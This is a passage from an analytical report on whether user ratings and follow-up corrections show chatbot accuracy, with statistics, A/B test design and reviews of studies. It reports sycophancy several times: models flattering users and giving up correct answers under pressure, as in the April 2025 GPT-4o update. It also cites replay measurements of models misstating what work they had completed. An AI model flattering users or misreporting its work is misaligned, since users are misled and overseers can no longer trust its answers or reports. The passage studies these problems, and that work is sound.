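In the experiment with planted errors, workers' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.63 with how correct they thought an answer was, but almost none with whether it was correct. They seem to have cared about accuracy without being able to judge it. If a company asks users to rate accuracy and finds that those scores rise and fall with its thumbs ratings, it still needs expert grades, because both measures reflect users' opinions.

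### When lay users notice errors

In a second experiment, Łajewska and colleagues varied how many sides of a question an answer covered. Twenty-seven workers rated answers to ten other questions, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. One version covered his disgrace and his later partial rehabilitation equally, another focused on the disgrace and only briefly mentioned his achievements in office, and a third covered only the disgrace. This time the differences affected satisfaction, and workers could tell which answers were more diverse and balanced.

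The likely reason is that readers can tell from the text alone that an answer is one-sided, but they have to know something about wine or look it up to tell that the Malbec answer is wrong. The two experiments also used different questions and different numbers of people, so this may not be the only reason for the contrast, but it fits the results elsewhere.

In the physics trial, only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. One had set up the coordinate axes in an unusual way, and the chatbot had marked a correct approach as wrong. The student, who could check the feedback against their own work, replied that the solution was correct and explained the axes. Nearly all of the other errors went unmentioned, even though Olympiad entrants are presumably better at physics than most people their age.

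Survivors of abuse also knew how a partner might react, which helped them judge the answers. They raised the fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments, and the experts independently found that answers often failed to warn that changing a password or a phone plan could make an abuser escalate. Other mistakes take technical knowledge to recognise. The experts counted 21 recommendations to use a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on a phone.

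The comments in that study gave more information about errors than the scores did. Fifty-four comments expressed doubt about whether the advice was reliable, while the scores did not distinguish perfect answers from imperfect ones. If a product lets users add a comment to a thumbs-down, an auditor should test the comments separately from the clicks.

In the first search experiment, workers rated how well they knew each topic. Those who felt more familiar with a topic reacted to the planted errors no differently, as far as the researchers could detect, possibly because they still didn't know the specific fact in question. Workers were also free to open the sources, but a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence in the answer, possibly because they didn't check.

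Telling people exactly what to look for may help more. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared lay people with clinically trained raters. Both groups looked for three behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice: soothing (comforting the writer), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the writer's account of what happened or who was to blame). Endorsing is not a factual error, and sometimes the writer deserves it, but agreement with what the user already thought was also the main problem in the Claude.ai conversations that received extra thumbs-up clicks.

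The researchers counted a behaviour as present or absent only if both trained raters agreed, and then took the majority vote of about three lay raters.

| Behaviour | Lay raters marked it when present | Lay raters left it unmarked when absent | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 73% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 73% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay people have particular trouble detecting endorsement, since they missed 12 of 30 instances. But the average in the last column, which is the AUC, is almost the same for all three behaviours. This suggests a milder interpretation, that the lay raters could tell whether endorsement was present about as well as they could for the other two behaviours, but were more reluctant to say that it was.

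The precise figures are also uncertain. The 60% comes from only 30 instances, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, against 0.80 for soothing), and individual lay raters hardly agreed about it at all. Still, an AUC of 0.73 is better than anything in the physics or search studies, though it took a list of behaviours to look for and the combined votes of several people, neither of which a user has when deciding whether to click a thumb.

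### When people rate whole assistants

A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot can use ratings even if users miss individual errors, as long as the better version gets higher ratings overall. Some of these studies compared different chatbots or several versions of the same one, and the better one did not reliably get higher ratings there either.

In the abuse study, survivors were most confident about following Aimee's advice, with an average rating of 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, but experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots. Survivors were least confident about Ruth (1.98), which did have the highest share of answers that were not fully accurate (62%). However, their low confidence in Ruth may have had little to do with accuracy. Ruth opens every answer with a standard preamble, and it received 41 of the 71 comments that an answer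 was overwhelming.

Lay raters in the emotional-support study also found versions that behaved differently about equally helpful. Across the full set of replies, the model agreed with the writer's interpretation 13 percentage points more often when Chi and colleagues told it to reply as a close friend than when they told it to reply as a therapist. Lay raters scored the friend version 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist version 2.78. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference under half a point as equivalent, which is generous on such a short scale, but they estimated the difference at only 0.10.

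A version that resists wrong claims can even get lower user ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to make four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the baseline had no special instructions. The researchers gave all four a general knowledge test and a test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

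| Version | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 points |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 points |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 points |

People were least satisfied with the version that held on to the most correct answers. Accuracy under pressure was about 51 points lower for the strongly agreeable version than for the baseline, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two.

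However, the participants in the experiment didn't rate any of the wrong answers from the accuracy tests. They discussed a four-day working week, single-use plastics and moderation on social media, which are matters of opinion. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits. Their results are good evidence that one instruction can make a chatbot more resistant to false claims and less popular, but they don't show that people given false answers prefer them.

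Effort can also lower ratings. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft Research in which 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used an interface that made them specify their goals and break down the task before the assistant produced a draft. Their first briefs were better organised and more actionable than the other group's, but they rated the assistant as less helpful and more mentally demanding. They also wrote better second briefs, after the researchers had removed the extra steps.

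The experiment measured the quality of a brief that a person and an assistant wrote together, so it provides little evidence about factual accuracy. It matters to an auditor because many ways of making answers more accurate also require more effort from the user. A chatbot that asks which country a tax question concerns, or which medicines someone already takes, will probably make fewer mistakes, but users may give it fewer thumbs-up ratings than a version that guesses.

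### How the range of quality affects the result

The correlation between ratings and accuracy also depends on how common errors are. If users dislike 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones whatever the error rate, the correlation (phi) is 0.33 when half of the answers are wrong, but only 0.18 when 5% are. A more accurate chatbot will therefore tend to show a weaker correlation.

Most of these studies had an uneven mix of good and bad answers. Four-fifths of the physics feedback was correct, while only about one in seven of the graded answers on abuse was perfect. All of the caregivers' answers came from GPT-4o, and the median score was 4 out of 5 for every quality, which Huang and colleagues say left little variation to analyse. The experiment with planted errors had nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, the most favourable mix for detecting a link, but still found almost none between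 errors and satisfaction. An uneven mix can't explain that result, so the errors must have been hard to see or seemed unimportant.

The seriousness of the errors also matters. Maus and colleagues counted feedback as incorrect if it contained any error in physics or mathematics, but a student who noticed a small calculation slip could reasonably still rate it a 4. Łajewska and colleagues planted isolated errors in answers that otherwise read normally. If users mostly react to errors that ruin an answer, the link between ratings and accuracy will be weaker in a study that groups minor and serious errors together than in one that looks only at serious errors. This is another reason for an audit to report severe errors separately, if the graded sample contains enough of them.

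Differences between raters also add noise. Huang and colleagues found that caregivers differed substantially in how generously they rated, and survivors of abuse agreed poorly about the same answers. Combining several people's ratings of one answer reduces this noise, as the majority votes did in the emotional-support study. In a product, each answer normally has only one reader, so there are no other ratings to combine.

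### From survey scales to thumbs clicks

A five-point scale can record small differences that a thumbs rating can't. The physics students' averages of 4.3 and 4.0 are both close to the top of the scale, so most of those ratings would probably have been thumbs-up. Converting survey scores into thumbs with a cut-off, such as counting 3 or below as a thumbs-down, would not solve the problem, because a mildly dissatisfied user may not click at all.

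Voluntary clicks could also track accuracy better than survey ratings do. The crowd workers were not planning a wine trip, and the lay raters in the emotional-support study were reading replies to somebody else, so neither group would find out what happened when someone followed the advice. In a product, a programmer who runs a chatbot's code and sees it crash has found an error, and may come back to give the answer a thumbs-down. If such users make up a large share of those who click, the clicks will contain information about accuracy that no survey of bystanders could, but they will contain less if most are reactions to tone or length.

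A company can find out whether users overlook errors or notice them but don't click by adding a short survey to its product. It would ask a random sample of users whether an answer seemed correct, have experts grade the same answers, and record whether the users had also clicked a thumb. If users say that most of the wrong answers seemed correct, the ratings miss errors because users don't notice them, and a more prominent button won't help. If users recognise many of the errors but rarely click, a better button or a direct question might help. The survey will also have selection bias, because some users will ignore it, but the company at least chooses whom to ask.

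An audit should be large enough to detect a weak correlation. With 800 graded answers, half liked and half disliked, the invented audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between clicks and grades in its sample. That is enough to distinguish a correlation as strong as the one in the example from one as weak as the planted errors produced. If the team finds no significant correlation, it should publish the range of correlations consistent with its data. An upper limit of 0.1 would mean the ratings are nearly useless for judging accuracy, but with an upper limit of 0.4 the team would need to grade more answers.

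## Comparing rating changes with accuracy changes across model versions

Comparing ratings from the month before a release with those from the month after is the simplest way to check whether a more accurate version of a chatbot also gets better ratings, but a release rarely changes only the model. In August 2026, ChatGPT's free users got a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), unlimited text chats and a button for longer thinking were to follow a week later. If free users' ratings had risen between July and September, the increase could have come from better answers or from relief at no longer running out of messages. Students returning to school in September would also have changed the mix of questions.

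### Running both versions at once

A randomised experiment, which software companies call an A/B test, avoids most of these problems.

1. Freeze both versions, including their instructions, search tools and settings.
2. Assign users to a version at random, over the same few weeks, and keep each user on the same version throughout.
3. Give both groups the same rating buttons, and display the answers in the same way and at the same speed.
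4. Count thumbs-up, thumbs-down and unrated answers for each version.
5. Have experts grade a random sample of each version's live answers, without knowing which version wrote them.
6. Have both versions answer the same random sample of past prompts, and have experts grade those answers too.
7. Calculate the change in ratings and the change in accuracy, each with its margin of error.

A version's name isn't enough to identify it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, covers a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats, while an older model with the same name stayed in use in the coding tool Codex. Some products also have a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it continuously trained ChatGPT's router on signals including users' preferences and measured correctness. If a router changes during a test, the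 product people are rating changes too, so the team should freeze the router and log which model wrote each answer.

Assigning each user to one version, instead of assigning each answer separately, keeps people from comparing the two versions as they go. The margins of error then have to account for several ratings from the same person, as in the earlier sections.

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but it doesn't make the users who choose to click comparable. Suppose each version gives 1,000,000 answers. The old version gets 4,800 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down, and the new one gets 3,800 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down. The thumbs-up share of the ratings falls from 80% to 76%, even though users clicked thumbs-down equally often. The team should therefore also report each kind of click per thousand answers.

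### Replaying real conversations

Accuracy on live traffic can stay flat even when the model has improved, because users who find that the new version handles difficult questions may ask it more of them. Having both versions answer the same past prompts shows how much the model itself has changed. But the ratings come from live traffic, so changes in ratings are best compared with changes in live accuracy.

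Replays are also more precise. Suppose both versions answer the same 800 prompts, and the new one corrects 64 of the old one's errors but makes 32 new ones. Accuracy rises by 4 points, from 85% to 89%, and the margin of error depends only on the prompts where the two verdicts differ:

1.96 × √(64 + 32 − 32²/800) / 800 = 2.4 points

With 800 separate live answers from each version, the margin would be 3.3 points, because one version might get easier questions by chance.

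OpenAI uses replays to forecast how often a new model will break its content rules or mislead users. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI randomly sampled text-only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It then replaced the last answer in each conversation with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol and labelled the new answers automatically.

To check the method, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 answer its own old conversations again. Although the model hadn't changed, the rates of rule-breaking in the replay typically differed from the original rates by a factor of 1.2. For misaligned behaviour, such as misstating what work the model had completed, the typical factor was 1.5. Some of the difference was chance, since many of these behaviours are rare.

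If a replay distorted the error rate by a factor of 1.2, a rate of 15% could come out as 12.5% or 18%. The old version therefore has to answer the prompts again too. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the replay. OpenAI compares one replay with another for this reason.

Removing personal details can make correct answers look wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that replays suggested GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had produced false positives, perhaps more for one model than the other. For example, a placeholder in the question could make a correct name in the answer look invented. Graders should see the same placeholders in both versions' answers and know what the placeholders replaced.

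A replay also keeps the old version's answers in the conversation. The user's later questions respond to those answers, and any mistakes in them remain in the new version's context. Using only opening prompts would avoid this but leave out follow-up questions, so it is better to include both and report their results separately. Coding tasks are harder to replay because the old version may have changed files or used outside services.

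Some correct answers change over time, so both versions should answer the prompts on the same day, and the experts should grade the answers by what was correct on that date.

### What a public benchmark can miss

A public benchmark (a published set of test questions with a scoring method) costs less than grading real conversations, but its mix of questions may be quite different from what users ask. Suppose a new version gains 10 points on mathematics and loses 2 on everything else. On a benchmark that is half mathematics, its score rises by 4 points. If only 5% of users' questions are mathematical, its accuracy in use falls by 1.4 points. If ratings also fell slightly, they would be tracking accuracy, but a company comparing them with the benchmark would conclude that they weren't.

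Benchmark questions also tend to be complete and neutral, while real users leave out context and push mistaken views. Naveed and Fain's four chatbot versions, for example, scored almost the same on a general knowledge test but very differently when a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer.

Two benchmarks on the same subject can show different amounts of improvement between model versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, but only about half a point higher on the original HealthBench. OpenAI thinks the original is nearing the point where noise hides further progress. A company that relied on the original would have compared its rating change with almost no change in accuracy.

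Benchmarks are still useful for spotting large changes in ability, and anyone can repeat them. However, scores depend on both the model and the test settings. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had configured the test wrongly.

### When the text is the same but the votes change

How a chatbot displays its answers can affect what people think of them. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. From March 2026, if a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to have it write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or to show a stored one all at once.

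The researchers found 265 texts that the site had shown both gradually and all at once. On average, a text won 57% of its decisive votes (votes that weren't ties) when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. When the same text appeared at once, voters also called it incorrect more often and judged it less complete and more superficial. In a broader comparison of answers to the same prompt, showing a stored answer at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points (±8.6).

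The site's designers had expected the opposite, that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may value an answer more if they can see work going into it, or may find text that appears gradually easier to follow. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

The effect on thumbs ratings could well be smaller, because a chatbot user normally sees one answer at a time. Visitors to compar:IA saw two side by side, so an answer that appeared instantly would stand out beside one that was still being written. But an accuracy improvement might change thumbs ratings by only a point or two, so even a much weaker display effect could hide that change.

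In 324,029 compar:IA conversations, congestion at the companies running the models slowed some answers regardless of their content. Chen and colleagues found no detectable advantage for slower answers in the votes, and could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. However, doubling the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. A delay that affects both answers can't influence a vote between them, but it can influence a thumbs rating, so speed may matter more for thumbs than it did for these votes.

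In an A/B test, both versions should display text gradually and at the same pace, and neither should use stored answers. If the new version is slower because it reasons for longer, the team can add a third group of users who get the old version with an artificial delay. Comparing the two old-version groups shows the effect of the delay, and comparing the delayed old version with the new one shows the effect of the answers themselves, including their length and tone as well as their accuracy.

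### Five invented releases

Suppose a company A/B tests each of five releases against the previous version. Each version in a test gets 6,000 ratings, about 80% of them thumbs-up, and experts grade both versions' answers to the same 800 prompts. For simplicity, assume accuracy changes by the same amount on live traffic as on these prompts. The last column shows how the thumbs-up share would change if users reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in the invented audit and nothing else affected their ratings.

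| Release | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in thumbs-up share (points) | Change expected from accuracy alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −3 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

To find the correlation between the accuracy changes and the rating changes, the analyst first subtracts the average from each column. The products of the two columns then add up to −2.0, and their squares add up to 29.2 and 2.5:

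r = −2.0 / √(29.2 × 2.5) = −0.23

The correlation (r) between rating changes and accuracy changes is weakly negative, but its 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.82, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative to a strong positive relationship. To calculate the interval, the analyst takes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(5 − 3), and converts the results back with the hyperbolic tangent. Leaving out the third release would change r to +0.05. With only five releases, r would have to be beyond about ±0.88 to be statistically significant.

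The rating changes are also about as small as chance would produce. The margin of error for the difference between two versions is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 6,000) = 1.4 points

Only the second release's rating change exceeds this margin, and only slightly. If no release had affected ratings, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one of the five changes would exceed it. The accuracy changes have margins of about 2.4 points, so only the first and third are clearly real.

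It would also have been hard to tell if ratings tracked accuracy perfectly, because the expected changes in the last column are all about as large as the noise or smaller. With this much error in both the ratings and the grades, r would average around 0.7 even if accuracy were the only thing that affected ratings.

The third release is the most informative. A 3-point fall in accuracy should have lowered the thumbs-up share by 1.1 points, but the share rose by 1.0. That gap is larger than chance usually produces, so something else, such as a friendlier tone, may have raised the ratings. The evidence is only suggestive, because the largest of five gaps will often look unusual. A company that chose releases by their ratings would have released this version and held back the fourth, which was probably more accurate than the version it replaced.

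Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of each change more precise. Cutting the margin to half a point would take about 49,000 ratings per version, or more than 8 million answers if users rate 0.6% of them, as in the invented audit. But more ratings don't increase the number of releases to compare. The company would need about 14 releases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.7, and about 29 for a correlation of 0.5.

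### Pooling many A/B tests

Few companies release 29 major versions of a chatbot in a reasonable time, but many run smaller A/B tests of new instructions, training data or search settings. Each test can add one pair of rating and accuracy changes if experts grade the answers from both versions. If 40 tests gave an r of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.22 to 0.70. Grading both versions' answers to 800 prompts in each of the 40 tests would take 64,000 grades, so most teams would need an LLM grader that they had checked against experts.

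Companies such as Google and Netflix have studied a similar problem with proxy metrics, which are quick measures that stand in for slow or expensive ones. For example, a company might use the number of programmes people watch in their first week as a proxy for whether they still subscribe a year later. To test a proxy, researchers pool past experiments and check whether the changes that raised it also raised the outcome. They need these experiments even if people who watch more tend to stay longer, because a change that makes everyone watch more may not make anyone stay. Similarly, wrong answers can get lower ratings than right ones within each version, yet ratings may not rise when a more accurate version arrives.

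Independent errors in the ratings and grades pull the pooled correlation towards 0, as in the five releases, but shared errors can create a correlation where there is none. Suppose a team runs 40 tests of changes that have no effect, and takes both the ratings and the grades from the same rated answers. Whenever one version happens to get easier questions, it will tend to get both better ratings and better grades. Across the tests, the correlation would be about 0.29, the answer-level phi from the invented audit.

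Grading replayed prompts from other conversations avoids this, because a lucky draw of questions in the ratings no longer affects the grades. So does taking the ratings from one half of the users and the graded answers from the other half. If a team has already used the same answers for both, it can estimate the shared error and subtract it:

covariance of real changes = covariance of measured changes − covariance of sampling errors

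Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation. The analyst has to remove sampling error from the standard deviations as well.

This correction needs dozens of tests. In the five-release example, the variance of the rating changes is 0.63, and noise alone would produce about 0.53, leaving only about 0.10. Because so little variance remains, the correction would change r from −0.23 to roughly −0.7, which can't be interpreted with only five releases.

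Each test also needs its own measurement of the old version. If the company measured every version once and subtracted each result from the next, an unusually high reading for one version would inflate the measured change from the previous version and shrink the measured change to the next.

The pooled tests should involve changes similar to the one the company wants to judge. A link between ratings and accuracy found across tests of search settings may not hold for a redesign that makes answers friendlier. It is least likely to hold for a version trained to earn thumbs-up clicks, because the training will reward anything that pleases users, even if it doesn't make answers more accurate.

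### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, a problem its A/B test had not revealed. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings. In its longer post about the episode, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

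Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. On 27 April it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In an earlier post, quoted by The Verge, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

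Testing the update on more users might not have helped, since they could have liked the flattery too. The A/B test measured approval, which the training had already pushed the model towards. The expert testers judged the update more accurately because they were assessing the model's behaviour instead of reacting to how it treated them. OpenAI's accounts include no accuracy grades for the two versions, so the episode shows that approval can rise while quality falls, but not whether the updated model made more factual errors.

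If a company trains on thumbs ratings, it should judge the new version by something the training didn't reward, such as expert grades on randomly chosen prompts. Holding back some ratings from training would show whether the model had merely learned the preferences of particular users, but not whether it had learned to flatter users in ways that most of them like.

### Tests on answers that users flagged

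OpenAI also uses feedback to choose test questions. For example, it tests factuality on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on these conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated (made-up or false) claims on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The table lists these figures alongside OpenAI's results for other models.

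| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Flagged by users | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers contain an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes subjects | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer errors; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |
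| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Finance, medicine and law | Answers with an error about 62% less common |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Finance, medicine and law | Answers with an error 68% less common |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer errors; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |

OpenAI adds that Astra's gains were largest when the model answered quickly with little reasoning. A brief revision to Astra's launch post cut the reported hallucination rate by 52% without a new release, so the details of a test can matter as much as a change of model.

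The launch posts for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol don't give the change in thumbs ratings, so readers can't tell from them whether users preferred the more accurate models. To compare ratings with accuracy, OpenAI would do best to use the share of answers that contain an error, because a thumbs rating applies to a whole answer. For GPT-5.5, that share fell by only 3%, even though the accuracy of individual claims improved more, because the model made more claims per answer.

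Shorter answers can contain fewer errors even if each claim is almost as likely to be wrong. The consultancy DataNorth reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* that the new model used roughly 30% fewer words than GPT-5.3 Instant. Suppose the old model made ten claims per answer, two of them wrong, and the new one made seven. If 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims means a lower count per answer, the new model would make about 1.25 wrong claims per answer, and the share of claims that were wrong would fall only from 20% to 18%. Users would see fewer errors mostly because the answers contained fewer claims. If the figure instead refers to the share of claims that were wrong, length would matter much less.

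### Why flagged prompts flatter the new version

Choosing prompts because an old version failed on them can make its successor look better even if it isn't, partly because some of the old version's failures were bad luck. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard, and a chatbot gets 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 15%. If a team collects 1,000 of its wrong answers, about 400 will be to hard prompts and 600 to easy ones. If the same version answers those prompts again, it will make about 300 errors (60% of 400 plus 10% of 600), a 70% drop with no change to the model.

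Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when someone measures them again, because luck contributed to the first result. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A fair test therefore needs new answers from both the old version and the new one.

New answers don't fix the problem completely, because some errors aren't random. For example, a model may have learned a wrong date and give it every time. Two versions might each make 150 such errors on the same 1,000 prompts, with both versions wrong on 60 of those prompts.

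| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The two versions are equally accurate. But if the team tests only the 150 prompts that the old version got wrong, the old version fails all of them again and the new one fails 60, so the new version appears to make 60% fewer errors. Testing only the prompts the new version got wrong would make the old version look better by the same amount.

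This bias in OpenAI's figures could be large if most of the flagged errors came from the model that OpenAI used for comparison. It would be smaller if they came from a model older than both models being compared, because the selection would not directly target either one's mistakes.

The GPT-5.6 result is what we would expect if selection explained much of the improvement. The new model repeated far fewer of the known mistakes but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so it may have replaced some old errors with new ones. Deliberately correcting known mistakes would produce the same pattern. GPT-5.5 Instant, however, improved less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts, so selection bias evidently doesn't always outweigh other effects. In this case, the flagged conversations may have been especially difficult.

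A company can make the test fairer by collecting equal numbers of flagged answers from each side of an A/B test and having both versions answer all the prompts again. In the example above, with 150 failures from each version, both would fail 210 of the 300 prompts, correctly showing no difference. The company should still measure the accuracy change on randomly chosen prompts, because flagged answers over-represent mistakes that users notice.

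## Regenerations, copy events and follow-up corrections as signs of error

In the invented audit, users gave a thumbs-down to only 0.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, mainly because so few users rate answers at all. People also react by replying, asking for another attempt, or copying the text and leaving. The log contains far more of these reactions than ratings, but whether they reveal more errors depends on what other reasons people have for them.

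### What counts as a correction

The log stores the user's next message, but someone has to decide whether it is a correction. "That's wrong, 2100 isn't a leap year" is easy to classify. "Are you sure?" and "I meant the Julian calendar" are harder, and researchers have used very different criteria for what counts as a correction.

Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of developers' messages to Google's coding assistant. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used one to classify 489,283 replies to chatbots from publicly shared conversations and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people try out and compare models. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan,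 Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 people used ChatGPT or Claude for a week while a hidden language model flagged answers that might have problems.

| Study | What the researchers counted | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Positive or negative tone | About 8% of turns |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer | 28.7% of replies to checkable answers |
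| Liu and colleagues | Any feedback, including praise and rephrased requests | 58% (LMSYS) and 88% (WildChat) of users' second messages |
| Elangovan and colleagues | Challenging or correcting an answer that the hidden model had flagged | 2.4% of next messages |

The broad definitions include many messages that are unrelated to errors. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although the plot may have been correct. In *WildFeedback* (2024), about half of the signs of dissatisfaction were requests for a revision. Other messages correct the chatbot's reading of the request. One student in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) wrote "no i mean without using boolean", which suggests the first request left something out.

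Some corrections never appear as replies. In a small survey for *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 12 of 17 people said they copy their previous prompt, change it and send it again. An analyst could search the log for near-identical prompts, but would also find people who are just experimenting. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examines WildChat users who send edited versions of the same story prompt, probably to revise the story.

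Automatic detection adds its own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 found 48% of the dissatisfied messages, and 83% of the messages it flagged were dissatisfied. Newer models may do better, but a team should still check its detector against a few hundred hand-labelled messages. If the detector misses half of the corrections, the audit will count only about half of the errors that users correct.

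A detector designed to measure mood can also discard evidence of errors. Nam and colleagues noticed that their model often labelled pasted error messages as negative, so they removed the error text and scored only what the developer had written. That makes sense for measuring frustration, but an error message pasted right after the chatbot's code may be the best evidence in the log that the code failed.

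An audit should count a reply as a correction only if it disputes the answer, and put requests for evidence and misread requests in separate categories. The team should also link each correction to the answer that contains the disputed statement, which may be several messages back.

### Whether corrections follow errors

In Google's data, 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative reply. The two were associated (p < 0.01, with a phi of about 0.5 when converted from the reported test statistic), so people who sound annoyed also tend to click thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues did not check either signal against correctness.

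Biswas and Lin also point out that a transcript can't show whether a challenge was right. People dispute answers for many reasons. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a student told ChatGPT that it was probably wrong because a friend had got 84 out of 100. Users were also more likely to check or challenge answers that expressed uncertainty, so a chatbot that expresses doubt may attract more follow-ups than one that makes the same error confidently.

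*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The study used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. A language model labeled whether the chatbot's position was correct and whether the user pushed back in the next message, by doubting or rejecting the answer or insisting on their own view.

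| Chatbot's position | Users pushed back when it was correct | Users pushed back when it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

In both rows, users pushed back about five percentage points more often when the answer was wrong, which gives an AUC of only 0.52. They pushed back about twelve points more often when the answer disagreed with them. Users pushed back more often on correct answers that disagreed with them than on incorrect answers that agreed with them.

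The link with accuracy may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. When a second language model judged the correctness of 150 of the disagreements, users pushed back against 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones. The two judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), and mistakes in judging correctness tend to make a real link look weaker. All of Huang's cases also involved users who had a view to defend. Someone who asks a factual question without expecting a particular answer may object less to a correct answer, but may also be less able to spot a mistake.

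Testing the signal on simulated users doesn't avoid these problems. Huang had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message in the same conversations. When the chatbot agreed with the user, Luna pushed back against 16% of correct answers and 58% of incorrect ones, sometimes disputing a claim that the user it was playing had made. Such a simulator would make follow-up corrections look far better at finding errors than they are.

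### Errors that users see and LLM judges miss

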